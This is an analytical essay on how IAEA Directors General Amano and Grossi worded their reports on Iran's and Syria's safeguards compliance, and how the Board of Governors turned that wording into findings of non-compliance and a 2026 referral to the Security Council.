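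Iran still denied that any coordinated weapons programme had existed, and it refused to discuss metalworking that it said had no nuclear purpose. Amano's conclusion about the years before 2003 therefore contradicted Iran's account, as his conclusion about Syria had contradicted Syria's.

Xinhua's *No credible evidence on Iran's atomic bomb plan after 2009* (2015) reported that Amano had warned in late November that the assessment would not deliver a "yes or no" answer. In *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* on 15 December, Amano (2015) promised "clear answers to two very important questions", whether Iran had worked on things relevant to a nuclear explosive and whether it was still doing so. Both statements were true, because he answered those two questions but did not tell the governors whether the earlier work amounted to a weapons programme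 or breached Iran's safeguards agreement.

Amano also reported no "credible indications" that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with the weapons work. This resembles ElBaradei's "no evidence" of 2003, but it is much easier to defend. ElBaradei was writing in the first year of the investigation, whereas Amano was writing after twelve years and had just said that Iran had done weapons-related work. It also takes less to count as an "indication" than as "evidence", so finding none means more. Still, Amano was describing what the IAEA had found, and did not claim to have verified that there was no diversion.

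The Board adopted a resolution on the assessment the same day, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reported, and closed its consideration of the item. Amano had said he hoped the report would let the governors "decide on the future course of action", but they had already largely chosen it, since the JCPOA was due to take effect.

### Who shaped the conclusions?

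Amano abolished the Office of External Relations and Policy Coordination, which critics had blamed for softening ElBaradei's reports. Findlay heard that Amano thought its staff were too close to ElBaradei. But Amano greatly enlarged his own executive office rather than hand the drafting back to the inspectors, and the office's advisers, whom Heinonen calls "mandarins", took part in writing reports. His chief of staff, Rafael Grossi, reportedly accompanied the head of safeguards to meetings with Iranian and Syrian representatives, allegedly to monitor the discussions.

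Secretariat officials told Findlay that Amano asked about technical points but did not try to change them. They said he cared more about whether he was comfortable with the conclusions, since he had to defend them before the Board. These officials spoke off the record while Amano was still their superior, so their account may be generous to him, but it fits the texts. The Syrian report contains many technical qualifications, but its conclusion is firm and avoids any word for a violation.

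Where the advisers sit may matter even if their advice is good, although Findlay thinks it does not. A Director General who changes none of the measurements can still decide what to conclude from them, and the governors mostly act on that conclusion.

### Too close to Washington?

The most damaging evidence for this charge came from American diplomats. In an October 2009 cable, which The Guardian published a year later, the American mission in Vienna reported that Amano considered himself "solidly in the U.S. court" on key strategic decisions, including Iran. The quoted words are the mission's summary of what he said, and Amano, who was about to take office, had reasons to please his largest backer. But a Director General who judges disputes between the United States and Iran should not have given either country that impression.

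Other leaked cables, which Findlay uses for the Syrian case, show that the Americans knew a good deal about the Secretariat's plans. Heinonen told them which inspections Amano had approved, and why. An adviser to the British prime minister told Amano that he could not "slay too many dragons at once", meaning that a special inspection in Syria might be too much on top of Iran. The cables do not show Western governments consistently pushing him to be tougher.

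Critics of the 2011 annex attacked its sources. Iran said that Amano had relied on "forged, fabricated and false information" from Western intelligence services without checking that it was authentic. According to Vatutin's *IAEA Demands Cooperation From Iran*, the Russian Foreign Ministry called the report a compilation that manipulated the facts. Havana Times reported that Cuba recalled the false claims made in 2003 about Iraqi weapons. Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, helped the critics' case by calling the report "the clearest confirmation of what the United States has long believed" (*Statement by Secretary Clinton on IAEA Board of Governors Resolution on Iran*, 2011).

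Judging by the annex, Iran was wrong to claim that nobody had checked the documents. The IAEA had compared them with other sources and questioned the government that supplied them. But the critics did find a real gap, because the forensic work the IAEA asked about was that government's own, and the annex does not describe any independent forensic test.

The broader charge that Amano wrote what Washington wanted is harder to support. American intelligence had concluded in 2007 that Iran stopped its weapons work in 2003 and had probably not resumed it. But Amano's first report, as Ynet noted, supported the view of America's allies that the work had continued. Russia and China both voted for the resolution of November 2011, despite the Russian ministry's complaint. Lieberman, in *Amano Vs. Elbaradei on Iran*, quotes a Reuters report in which a Vienna analyst gave a simpler explanation for the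 change of tone. The analyst said that Amano had not lived through the Iraq crisis as ElBaradei had, so he did not see it as his priority to find every possible way to get Iran to cooperate.

### Saying too little after 2016

Once the JCPOA took effect in January 2016, the criticism came from the opposite side. In *Replacing IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, Asculai and Landau (2019), two analysts at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, credited Amano with starting out more professionally than ElBaradei but called his later reports "halfhearted and at best partial". They thought he had come to care more about preserving the deal than about finding out whether Iran was still working on weapons.

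Asculai and Landau gave two examples. Inspectors did not return to the Parchin military site after samples taken in September 2015 turned up suspicious material, and the IAEA was slow to use the archive of Iranian weapons documents that Israel revealed in 2018. That year an IAEA spokesperson restated the agency's 2015 assessment (IAEA 2018). Asculai and Landau also objected that Amano withheld important information on grounds of confidentiality, which they said had "no basis in the IAEA Statute".

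That last claim goes too far, since Findlay says the Statute requires confidentiality about what inspectors learn. Amano's defenders could also point out that his instructions had changed. The Security Council had provided for ending its earlier resolutions on Iran, which had required much of the detail in the older reports, and the Board had closed the weapons file. Asculai and Landau concede that the Board did not press him to look harder.

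Amano said in 2015 that all his reports were "factual, technically sound and balanced". A report can fit that description and still leave out a question that the Board needs to know about. Confidentiality may justify withholding a document or the name of a site, but it does not prevent a Director General from telling the Board that he has unanswered questions. Amano died in office in July 2019, before the IAEA's questions about undeclared Iranian sites came to dominate the reports.

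## How has Grossi worded his reports, and what has the Board done?

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, became Director General in December 2019. Earlier that year, inspectors had found particles of processed uranium in samples from Turquzabad, a site near Tehran that Iran had never declared, and the matter was still unresolved when he took office. Inspectors also wanted to visit two other undeclared places. Over the next six years the Board passed six resolutions about these sites, the last of which found Iran in non-compliance. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's declared nuclear plants, and the dispute shifted to uranium that inspectors had already counted.

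| Date | Grossi's key words | The Board's response | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Iran had "denied access" to two sites | Called on Iran to give access promptly | 25–2–7 |
| June 2022 | Iran's explanations were not "technically credible" | Called on Iran to clear up the questions urgently | 30–2–3 |
| November 2022 | No progress on the same questions | Decided it was "essential and urgent" that Iran explain the particles | 26–2–5 |
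| June 2024 | The questions remained unresolved | Repeated its demands | 20–2–12 |
| November 2024 | The questions remained unresolved | Asked for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" | 19–3–12 |
| June 2025 | Iran "did not declare" material and activities at three sites | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19–3–11 |
| November 2025 | "a matter of serious concern and a matter of compliance" | Demanded an account of Iran's uranium "without delay" | 19–3–12 |
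| June 2026 | "a matter of proliferation concern and of compliance" | Repeated its findings of June 2025 | 21–3–10 |
| September 2026 | The same, with "serious" added in his speech | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23–3–8 |

### From "denied access" to "not technically credible"

Grossi began in June 2020 by noting "with serious concern" that Iran had denied inspectors access for more than four months to two places they had asked to see under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying. Iran replied that it had no duty to answer allegations about its past. Grossi could make this accusation as safely as Blix had made his against North Korea in 1993, because Iran's own letters proved the refusal. That month the Board called on Iran to give access. In August Grossi flew to Tehran, and Iran agreed to let the inspectors in.

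By 2022 inspectors had visited the sites, and Grossi was complaining about Iran's explanations for what they had found there rather than about access. He wrote that the explanations were not "technically credible", which is a judgment. Other laboratories could have tested that judgment, but the governors did not have the samples and had to rely on him.

He was still using the phrase three years later. In his 9 June 2025 statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025), he said that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and that Iran had "repeatedly either not answered, or not provided technically credible answers to" the IAEA's questions. He also said that Iran had tried to "sanitize" the sites, which goes further than calling an explanation weak because it accuses Iran of trying to remove evidence.

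In February 2021 Iran reduced what inspectors could see. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, a rule under which a state sends the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Grossi used direct legal language about the code, telling the Board that Iran's decision was "contrary to its legal obligations". Amano had been nearly as direct in 2010, when he called Iran's failure to give early notice of new plants "inconsistent with its obligation".

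Grossi could be blunt about the code because Iran had openly announced its decision and Article 39 of its safeguards agreement allows such arrangements to change only if the IAEA agrees. The uranium particles were potentially far more serious, but in that case he had to infer what Iran had done.

In November 2024 the Board asked him to make that inference by requesting an assessment of "the possible presence or use of undeclared nuclear material" in connection with all past and present outstanding issues. It had made a similar request of ElBaradei in August 2005, a month before its first finding of non-compliance against Iran. After such a request, the Director General can still choose his words, but he can no longer put off a conclusion by reporting that work continues.

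### The report of May 2025 and the finding

Grossi delivered the assessment (document GOV/2025/25) on 31 May 2025. In his statement on 9 June, he summarised its main conclusion that the three sites, and possibly others, had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran had run until the early 2000s, and that some of the activities had used undeclared nuclear material.

Grossi went beyond Amano's final assessment of 2015 by saying that Iran had used nuclear material it never declared. Amano had described a "coordinated effort" on weapons-related work and reported no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with it. But Grossi called the programme "nuclear" and did not say in his statement that its purpose was to make weapons.

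Grossi also explained why Iran's old programme still mattered. He said the IAEA could not determine whether the material was "still outside of safeguards" because Iran had not declared it. Without that statement, Iran could have argued that the report was only about history.

Grossi said that Iran "did not declare nuclear material and nuclear-related activities" at the three sites, but he did not use the words "breach" or "non-compliance" anywhere in the passage on Iran. Since the Safeguards Glossary reserves "undeclared" for material that a state was required to declare, he was in effect accusing Iran of a breach. Amano had done the same with Syria's reactor in 2011, and in both cases the Board then used the term "non-compliance".

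On 12 June the governors adopted the resolution GOV/2025/38. As the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by Grossi, later recalled, they made two findings:

- "Iran's many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities, "as detailed in GOV/2025/25", constituted non-compliance.
- "Consistent with Article 19" of Iran's agreement (the model's paragraph 19), the IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material".

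The Board had combined the same two grounds against North Korea in 1993. The first finding is narrower than many accounts suggest. The governors found Iran in non-compliance for how it had responded since 2019 to inspectors' questions about a secret programme from before the early 2000s, not for running that programme. Iran's recent conduct was easier to prove, and relying on it meant the Board did not have to reopen its 2015 decision to close the file on Iran's past weapons work.

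Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The governors put off reporting Iran to the Security Council, as they had after their 2005 finding.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* said Grossi's report was clear evidence that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations, but noted that he had found no evidence of a current illicit programme. That second point became the main subject of a public quarrel over the following week.

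### The attack and the quarrel over the report

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, the day after the vote. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. On 13 June Grossi told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, whatever the circumstances. He cited General Conference resolutions under which an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter and the IAEA Statute.

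On 17 June Grossi told CNN that the IAEA had no proof of "a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon". Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, replied that the statement came too late. He accused Grossi of obscuring the point in a biased report that Western governments then used to obtain the finding of non-compliance. Alvira describes Iran's accusations of partiality as a political attack on the IAEA alongside Iran's military response to Israel.

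Baghaei's charge is wrong about the report, which said that the IAEA had found no sign of a current secret programme. Readers such as the Arms Control Association noticed this before the bombing began. The charge is stronger against Grossi's statement of 9 June, in which he told the governors about an old secret programme, material that might still be hidden and a stock of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. His mistake was to leave out the reassuring finding and then state it on television once the war had started. Critics had attacked ElBaradei in 2003 for including a reassuring sentence in his report.

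The dates do not show that the report led to the attack. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, six months before Grossi finished his assessment. The finding may have made the attack easier to justify, which is reason enough to word such a report carefully. But Grossi could hardly have withheld conclusions the Board had ordered him to provide.

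Iran also accused two inspectors of misconduct. After inspecting the Fordow enrichment plant on 14 May, they had taken some pages describing its interior to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 3 September, Grossi called this an "oversight", expressed regret and said that the inspectors had returned the pages by 26 May. Iran called it a "breach" of the safeguards agreement and barred the two inspectors. Grossi called the ban "unjustified" because, in his view, nobody had broken confidentiality.

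In November 2026, Iranian diplomats accused Grossi of a double standard over attacks on nuclear facilities, according to *Iran's Vienna mission slams Grossi's 'selective outrage' over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. Grossi had already rejected this criticism in his June 2026 statement to the Board, published by the IAEA (2026). He said that an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo", and that the IAEA had "no double or triple standards".

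Grossi does write differently about Iran than about its attackers, though. He named Israel and the United States as the attackers and quoted the rule against such attacks, but his reports did not say that the two countries had broken it. He often did say that Iran had broken its obligations, as in "contrary to its legal obligations". The contrast understandably annoyed Iran, but he can defend it, because his reports are about whether Iran is keeping its safeguards agreement, and the Board did not ask him to judge the bombing.

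### What "unable to verify" meant after the bombing

Before 13 June 2025, inspectors knew a lot about Iran's declared uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent uranium-235, and had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. On 12 June the Board still found that the IAEA was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion, because Iran had failed to explain the particles. Grossi had directed the Board's attention in his report to undeclared material from a programme that ended some twenty years earlier.

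A day later the IAEA began to lose track of the declared uranium as well. The reasons changed several times:

- **June 2025.** The IAEA stopped all inspections for safety reasons, and Iran agreed. By the end of the month it had withdrawn its inspectors from the country.
- **July 2025.** Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. It made inspections depend on a decision by its Supreme National Security Council.
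- **September to November 2025.** Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites, turned them away from others, and kept them out of every bombed one.
- **20 November 2025.** Iran ended the Cairo agreement on the day the Board demanded an account of its uranium.
- **28 February 2026.** The United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections a second time.
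- **June 2026.** Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but to no other site.

"Unable to verify" is accurate for this whole period, but Iran's responsibility varied. In June 2025 the inspectors stayed away because they could not safely go, but that autumn Iran refused to let them inspect undamaged sites.

This matters because people have long disagreed about whether paragraph 19 applies when the state did not cause the Agency's inability to verify. If it does, the Board could use the paragraph as soon as the bombs fell. Otherwise, the Board needed to show that Iran was contributing to that inability.

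Grossi at first distinguished between the causes of the break in inspections. In his September 2025 report, he called the withdrawal of the inspectors "necessary" and Iran's "subsequent decision to suspend cooperation" "deeply regrettable". He also described verification of the highly enriched uranium as "overdue", since the IAEA aims to be able to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month.

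In October the IAEA wrote to Iran about inspections of undamaged sites, which Iran had prevented. The letter urged Iran to let the inspections go ahead "to avoid a situation in which Iran would not be fulfilling its obligations", according to Grossi's report of 12 November, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran had already turned inspectors away, so the IAEA was describing as a future danger something that had arguably happened.

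In the same November report, Grossi wrote that the unverified uranium was of "serious concern" and "a matter of compliance" with Iran's safeguards agreement. With the second phrase, one of his more useful coinages, he presented the issue to the governors as a legal one but left them to say whether Iran had complied. The phrase would have been bold a year earlier, but the Board had since made its finding, so Grossi could raise compliance without appearing to judge it before the Board did.

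The IAEA came closer to the words of paragraph 19 in a letter of 29 January 2026, which told Iran that without reports and access the agency would be unable to conclude "that there had been no diversion" of declared material. By June, Grossi had told the Board in the Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025 (GOV/2026/24) that the IAEA was unable to draw a conclusion about the declared material it could not check.

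Throughout his dispute with Iran, ElBaradei could write that the declared material was accounted for. Grossi could no longer give that assurance. This was a serious loss because the declared material now included uranium much closer to weapons grade than anything Iran had in ElBaradei's time.

The Board then reused the earlier wording, although the problem had changed. In its resolution of 10 June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board "further reiterates" that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. Most of the uranium at issue was different from the previous June's, and the bombing had contributed to the IAEA's inability to verify, but the word "reiterates" suggests that nothing had changed.

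### From "proliferation concern" to the Security Council

Grossi's report of 4 June 2026 (GOV/2026/33) gives the fullest account of what the IAEA did not know. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr site, and Iran had sent no information about the status of the rest. The IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran still had or where it was.

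Grossi wrote in his summary that the lack of access to the uranium for nearly a year was "a matter of proliferation concern and of compliance" with the safeguards agreement. "Proliferation concern" is more specific than the "serious concern" of November, because it refers to the risk that the uranium could end up in weapons. But he dropped "serious", so a governor could not tell whether the new phrase was stronger or weaker. He also acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" and that Iran had cooperated at Bushehr.

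Six days later, the governors quoted his phrase in their resolution, adding "noting with grave concern" before it. They recalled the finding of non-compliance and declared it "essential and urgent" that Iran provide complete information and all the access the IAEA required. They said they were ready to address the "timing and content" of a report to the Security Council, but did not yet send one.

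During the summer Iran gave inspectors no access to any declared facility. Grossi again wrote of "proliferation concern" and compliance in his report of 1 September (GOV/2026/50). He used the word "serious" again when he spoke to the governors on 7 September, calling the situation "a matter of serious proliferation concern", according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

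Two days later the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four sponsors (the United States, Britain, France and Germany) called this a "mandatory obligation" under the Statute. They said the Board had "deferred" it four times after June 2025 to give Iran a chance to change course.

The sponsors thus adopted the strict reading of Article XII.C, in which "shall report" makes reporting mandatory. But they also treated the timing as the Board's decision, and fifteen months passed between the finding and the report. Because the Board can postpone a report for as long as it thinks useful, its duty to report is not very different from a discretion.

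The resolution (GOV/2026/61) asked Grossi to send it to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) adds that two earlier resolutions and his latest report went with it. Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution. The Council learned little new, because Grossi was already sending it his reports on Iran. The Board had requested this in November 2025, after the old UN sanctions resolutions came back into force.

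The practical effect has been small. The Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act, since Russia and China can veto any resolution. Iran had threatened to retaliate, but it let inspectors back into Bushehr from 12 to 15 September, days after the vote. In October Grossi appeared before the Council and called access "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

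In his report of 13 November, Grossi singled out a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and had agreed to an inspection. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June but cancelled when the bombing started. Seventeen months later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. It was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not permitted an inspection or let it see the plans.

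Unlike "serious", "increasingly" shows how Grossi's view has changed from his earlier one. The change is understandable, because each passing month made it harder to explain the IAEA's lack of knowledge by the cancelled visit of June 2025.

Reuters also quoted the report as calling the lack of information and access "a matter of serious proliferation concern". The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) quoted the phrase without "serious", though both agencies had seen the confidential text. If a reporter can leave the word out without noticing any loss, it probably means less than the drafters in Vienna think.

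Grossi was also conciliatory in the report, encouraging Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would allow inspectors to return. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). In early December, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's Leader had not authorised talks (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

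### Iran's case and the majority's answer

Iran argues that the bombing, and the threat of more, made normal inspections impossible. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks had made the normal implementation of safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Reza Najafi, its ambassador in Vienna, told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In November he said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

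Baghaei concluded from this that there was no basis for going to the Security Council "because Iran has not been in non-compliance". He said the attacks had caused whatever the Board called violations. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the decision lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

The majority had a good answer to Baghaei on the finding of non-compliance. The Board made that finding the day before the bombing began, and it concerned undeclared sites and unanswered questions. The bombing of Natanz and Fordow cannot explain why Iran had already failed for six years to account for uranium particles at Turquzabad.

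It is stronger on the declared uranium. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the sponsors accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said that, according to the IAEA, "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" kept inspectors from the bombed sites. They also insisted, as Grossi repeatedly has, that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

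The first of these points does not fully answer Iran's objection, because a site that is technically safe to enter can still be attacked. Iran was worried about this as well as about radiation and collapsed tunnels. In a letter that Grossi cited in November, it referred to "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president to attack its nuclear facilities again.

But Iran could have provided much of what it withheld without anyone visiting a bombed site. Article 68 of its agreement obliges it to send a special report "without delay" on the affected plants and material, and it can write that report in Tehran. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran had also refused inspections at several sites that had not been bombed. The risk of attack doesn't excuse these refusals as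 it might excuse keeping inspectors out of a damaged tunnel.

Iran's best reply is that a truthful special report would tell the IAEA where the surviving uranium is, and that this information could reach the governments that bombed Iran. In November, Iran complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for assurances that nobody would disclose or exploit what the IAEA learns. This fear is reasonable and supports strict limits on who sees the report, but Iran has used it to justify sending nothing.

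In such cases, paragraph 76(d) of the model agreement requires the state to arrange an alternative with the IAEA. The Cairo agreement of September 2025 came close to this, since Grossi accepted that the procedures should take account of Iran's security concerns. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* quotes him calling it "an important step in the right direction". Iran ended the agreement ten weeks later, and so gave up its best evidence that it wanted to cooperate within the rules. The Western governors share some responsibility, because they went ahead with a resolution that month after Iran had warned them it would damage cooperation.

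Iran also noted, correctly, that roughly a third of the Board opposed the September resolution or withheld support. That affects the decision's political weight but not its validity, since the Statute requires only a simple majority of those voting.

### What Grossi says outside his reports

Grossi speaks to the press much more often than the other two Directors General did, and his spoken remarks sometimes go further than his written ones. For example, in March 2026 he said the IAEA believed a significant amount of Iran's highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA has also said it believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. But in the June report to the Board, Grossi wrote that the IAEA "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile.

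The two can be reconciled because Grossi was stating what inspectors had verified in the report and giving an assessment in public. The June report mentions the evidence behind that assessment: the tunnels had held uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, and satellite pictures had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. But it does not contain the assessment itself, so governors could learn more from newspapers than from the report about what the IAEA thought had happened to the uranium.

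Amano handled a similar problem better with Syria's reactor, when he put both his assessment and the evidence in his report. Grossi could do the same with the uranium by stating how much the IAEA believes is at Isfahan, how confident it is and why. The Board should want an estimate in a report because it commits the IAEA more than an answer at a press conference does. Grossi may avoid giving one for the same reason.

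Grossi also engages in diplomacy personally. In his June 2025 statement he told the governors that he had been working "closely and intensively" with both Iran and the United States to support their negotiations. In February 2026 he attended two rounds of indirect talks between them in Geneva and advised on verification. The second round was on 26 February. He issued a report on Iran on 27 February, and the war began on 28 February.

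This work sometimes gives the IAEA access that it would not get by writing letters. The clearest cases are the visits of 2020 and the inspections that followed the Cairo agreement. But the work also means that Grossi reports on a state's conduct while trying to persuade that state to sign an agreement. He does not hide this. He regularly ends his reports on Iran with a paragraph supporting a diplomatic solution, which is a political recommendation even if few governors would object.

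Grossi sometimes also interprets agreements between other parties. In June 2026 he said publicly that a preliminary deal between the United States and Iran required access for his inspectors. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until there was a final agreement. Grossi's statement put pressure on Iran, but he also took a side in a dispute over an agreement to which the IAEA was not a party.

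Grossi, who has also been a candidate for UN Secretary-General, has good reasons to discuss his reports in public. The Board meets only a few times a year, and the reports it receives start out confidential, though journalists usually have them within hours. A Director General who explains them himself can correct misreadings. But the governors vote on the written report, while the public and the governments that might use force also hear the interviews. On 17 June 2025, when war had already begun, he explained on television a limit to his findings that he had left out of his speech to the Board eight days before.

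## Did the wording change what the Board decided?

The Board has found states in non-compliance without the Director General first using that term. His conclusions about what happened seem to matter, as do the phrases that governors copy into their resolutions. But his choice of legal term explains little about which states the Board found in non-compliance or reported to the Security Council. *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay 2015) lists the Director General's terms alongside the Board's for the eight states whose violations had reached the Board by then. The table below adds the votes (for, against and abstaining) and Iran's second case.

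| Case | Director General's strongest term | Board's term | Form of response | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | "non-compliance" | non-compliance | Resolution, 31–1–3 | Already handling the case |
| Romania, 1992 | "non-compliance" (oral report) | non-compliance | Chair's statement | Told for information only |
| North Korea, 1993 | "non-compliance" | non-compliance; "not able to verify" | Resolution, 28–2–4 | Reported |
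| Iran, 2003–2006 | "breaches" | non-compliance | Resolution, 22–1–12 | Reported five months later |
| Libya, 2004 | "breach" | non-compliance | Resolution | Told for information only |
| South Korea, 2004 | "failures"; "serious concern" | The Director General's terms | Chair's summary | Not reported |
| Egypt, 2005 | "repeated failures"; "concern" | The Director General's terms | Chair's summary | Not reported |
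| Syria, 2011 | No word for a violation; "should have been declared" | "breach"; non-compliance | Resolution, 17–6–11 | Reported |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | "did not declare" (on the undeclared sites) | non-compliance; "not able to verify" | Resolution, 19–3–11 | Reported fifteen months later |

The Board used "non-compliance" in seven of the nine cases, including four in which the Director General had not. In the other two, South Korea and Egypt, it repeated his milder terms. It has never used a weaker term than his.

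One explanation is that the Director General's wording sets a minimum for the Board's, because governors find it awkward to be milder than the inspectors' chief. Another is that Directors General avoid terms they expect the Board to reject. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right, and both may be true.

### How a phrase could affect a vote

The Director General's words could satisfy the legal condition in paragraph 19, give undecided governments a reason to vote, or supply text for the Board to copy. Each of these has a clear example, but the one about undecided governments shows only that others tried to persuade them.

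Under paragraph 19, the Director General's words have a legal function because the Board has to base its action on what he has reported. On 31 March 1993, Director General Hans Blix wrote that the IAEA was "unable to verify that there has been no diversion" in North Korea. The next day the Board made that finding under the corresponding article of North Korea's agreement.

But the Board also found North Korea in non-compliance, which was enough to send the case to the Security Council. The Board combined the same two grounds against Iran in 2025. It did not rely on paragraph 19 alone in any of the nine cases, so it is unclear whether a majority would ever report a state only because the IAEA could not verify something.

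The Director General doesn't have to use the exact words of paragraph 19 either. In the June 2026 resolution, published by the IAEA, the governors noted Grossi's statement that the agency was "unable to draw a conclusion" about uranium it could not check. They then restated their own finding in that paragraph's language.

The best candidate for a case where the wording swayed undecided governments is Iran in 2026. Votes in favour of resolutions on Iran rose from 19 in November 2025 to 21 in June 2026 and 23 in September, while abstentions fell from 12 to 10 to 8. The Board's membership changes only once a year, after the General Conference in September, so the same governments were probably voting each time. A net four of them switched from abstaining to voting in favour.

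Over the same months, Grossi's phrase changed from "serious concern" to "proliferation concern". Before the September vote, the four Western sponsors read his conclusion to the Board and called it "stark". According to the UK government's text of their speech, they argued that, "given this", more time was unlikely to change Iran's course.

So governments did use his words to ask for votes, but other things could have won those votes. Iran had kept inspectors out of every declared facility all summer, and that alone could have led a governor to change sides. Governors also had little to lose by then in voting in favour. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) described the referral as largely symbolic.

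The number of votes open to persuasion was also small. The four sponsors thanked thirteen co-sponsors in September 2026. If all seventeen had seats on the Board, only six of the 23 votes in favour came from governments that had not sponsored or co-sponsored the text. In the Syrian vote of 2011, according to Findlay's list, four of the 17 votes in favour came from such governments, namely Cameroon, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

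In both votes the sponsors alone outnumbered the opponents, so the resolutions would have passed even if every other supporter had abstained. The Director General's words may have persuaded some sponsors to act, or made it harder for doubtful governments to vote against, but the votes of undecided governments did not decide either result.

From 2022, Grossi complained that Iran's explanations for the uranium particles were not "technically credible". The Arms Control Association's *Iran Activates Centrifuges After IAEA Rebuke* reports that in November 2024 the Board reaffirmed that it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to provide "technically credible explanations" for uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad. Neither the Statute nor the model agreement contains that standard, so the Board almost certainly took it from him.

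Copying the phrase changed what Iran had to do. To meet the Board's demand, Iran now had to give an answer that satisfied the IAEA's specialists. Grossi became responsible for both judging whether Iran had done what the Board asked and reporting the result. This is the strongest evidence that a Director General's wording has effects, although it changed what the Board demanded, not whether the Board would make a demand.

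The governors often adopt the Director General's description of the problem but choose their own adjectives, as they did with ElBaradei's "serious concerns" in 2003. In November 2022, according to Crisis Group, they expressed "profound concern" at the lack of progress. South Korea is an exception. Goldschmidt quotes the chair as announcing that the Board "shared the Director General's view" that the failures there were "of serious concern".

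### Decisions that the wording did not predict

Syria is the simplest example showing that the Board doesn't need a legal term from the Director General. Amano used no word for a violation in May 2011, and the Board itself introduced both "breach" and "non-compliance".

But his report still mattered. From November 2008 to February 2011, the Board received reports on Syria that contained concerns but no conclusion about what the bombed building had been, and it made no finding. It made one sixteen days after Amano wrote that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The governors needed a conclusion about the facts, but could decide the legal question themselves.

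Iran's first case suggests that a mild report does not protect a state. ElBaradei's report of September 2005 was fairly favourable, but three weeks later the Board found Iran in non-compliance, relying on the breaches he had listed in November 2003. A Director General therefore cannot take back the word "breach" by later writing "good progress", because the governors can return to the older report whenever a majority wants to.

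The same case shows that a strong legal term may have no immediate effect. The Director General had used the word "breaches", but the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council in November 2003. According to Goldschmidt, the main reason was Iran's agreement with France, Germany and Britain the month before. The three foreign ministers had told Iran that if it carried out its promises, the Board should be able to resolve "the immediate situation". People understood this to mean that the three countries would not seek a report to the Security Council.

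The phrase "serious concern" has an even weaker connection with outcomes. On Iran alone, it came before a resolution without a finding in 2003, a call for dialogue in 2011, and specific demands in 2020 and 2025. The Board adopted no resolution on South Korea.

The phrase "technically credible" was no better at predicting votes. In June 2022, when Grossi used it to reject Iran's explanations, 30 governors voted against Iran. In November 2024, when the Board put the phrase into its own resolution, only 19 did. Changes in the Board's membership between the two votes explain some of the difference.

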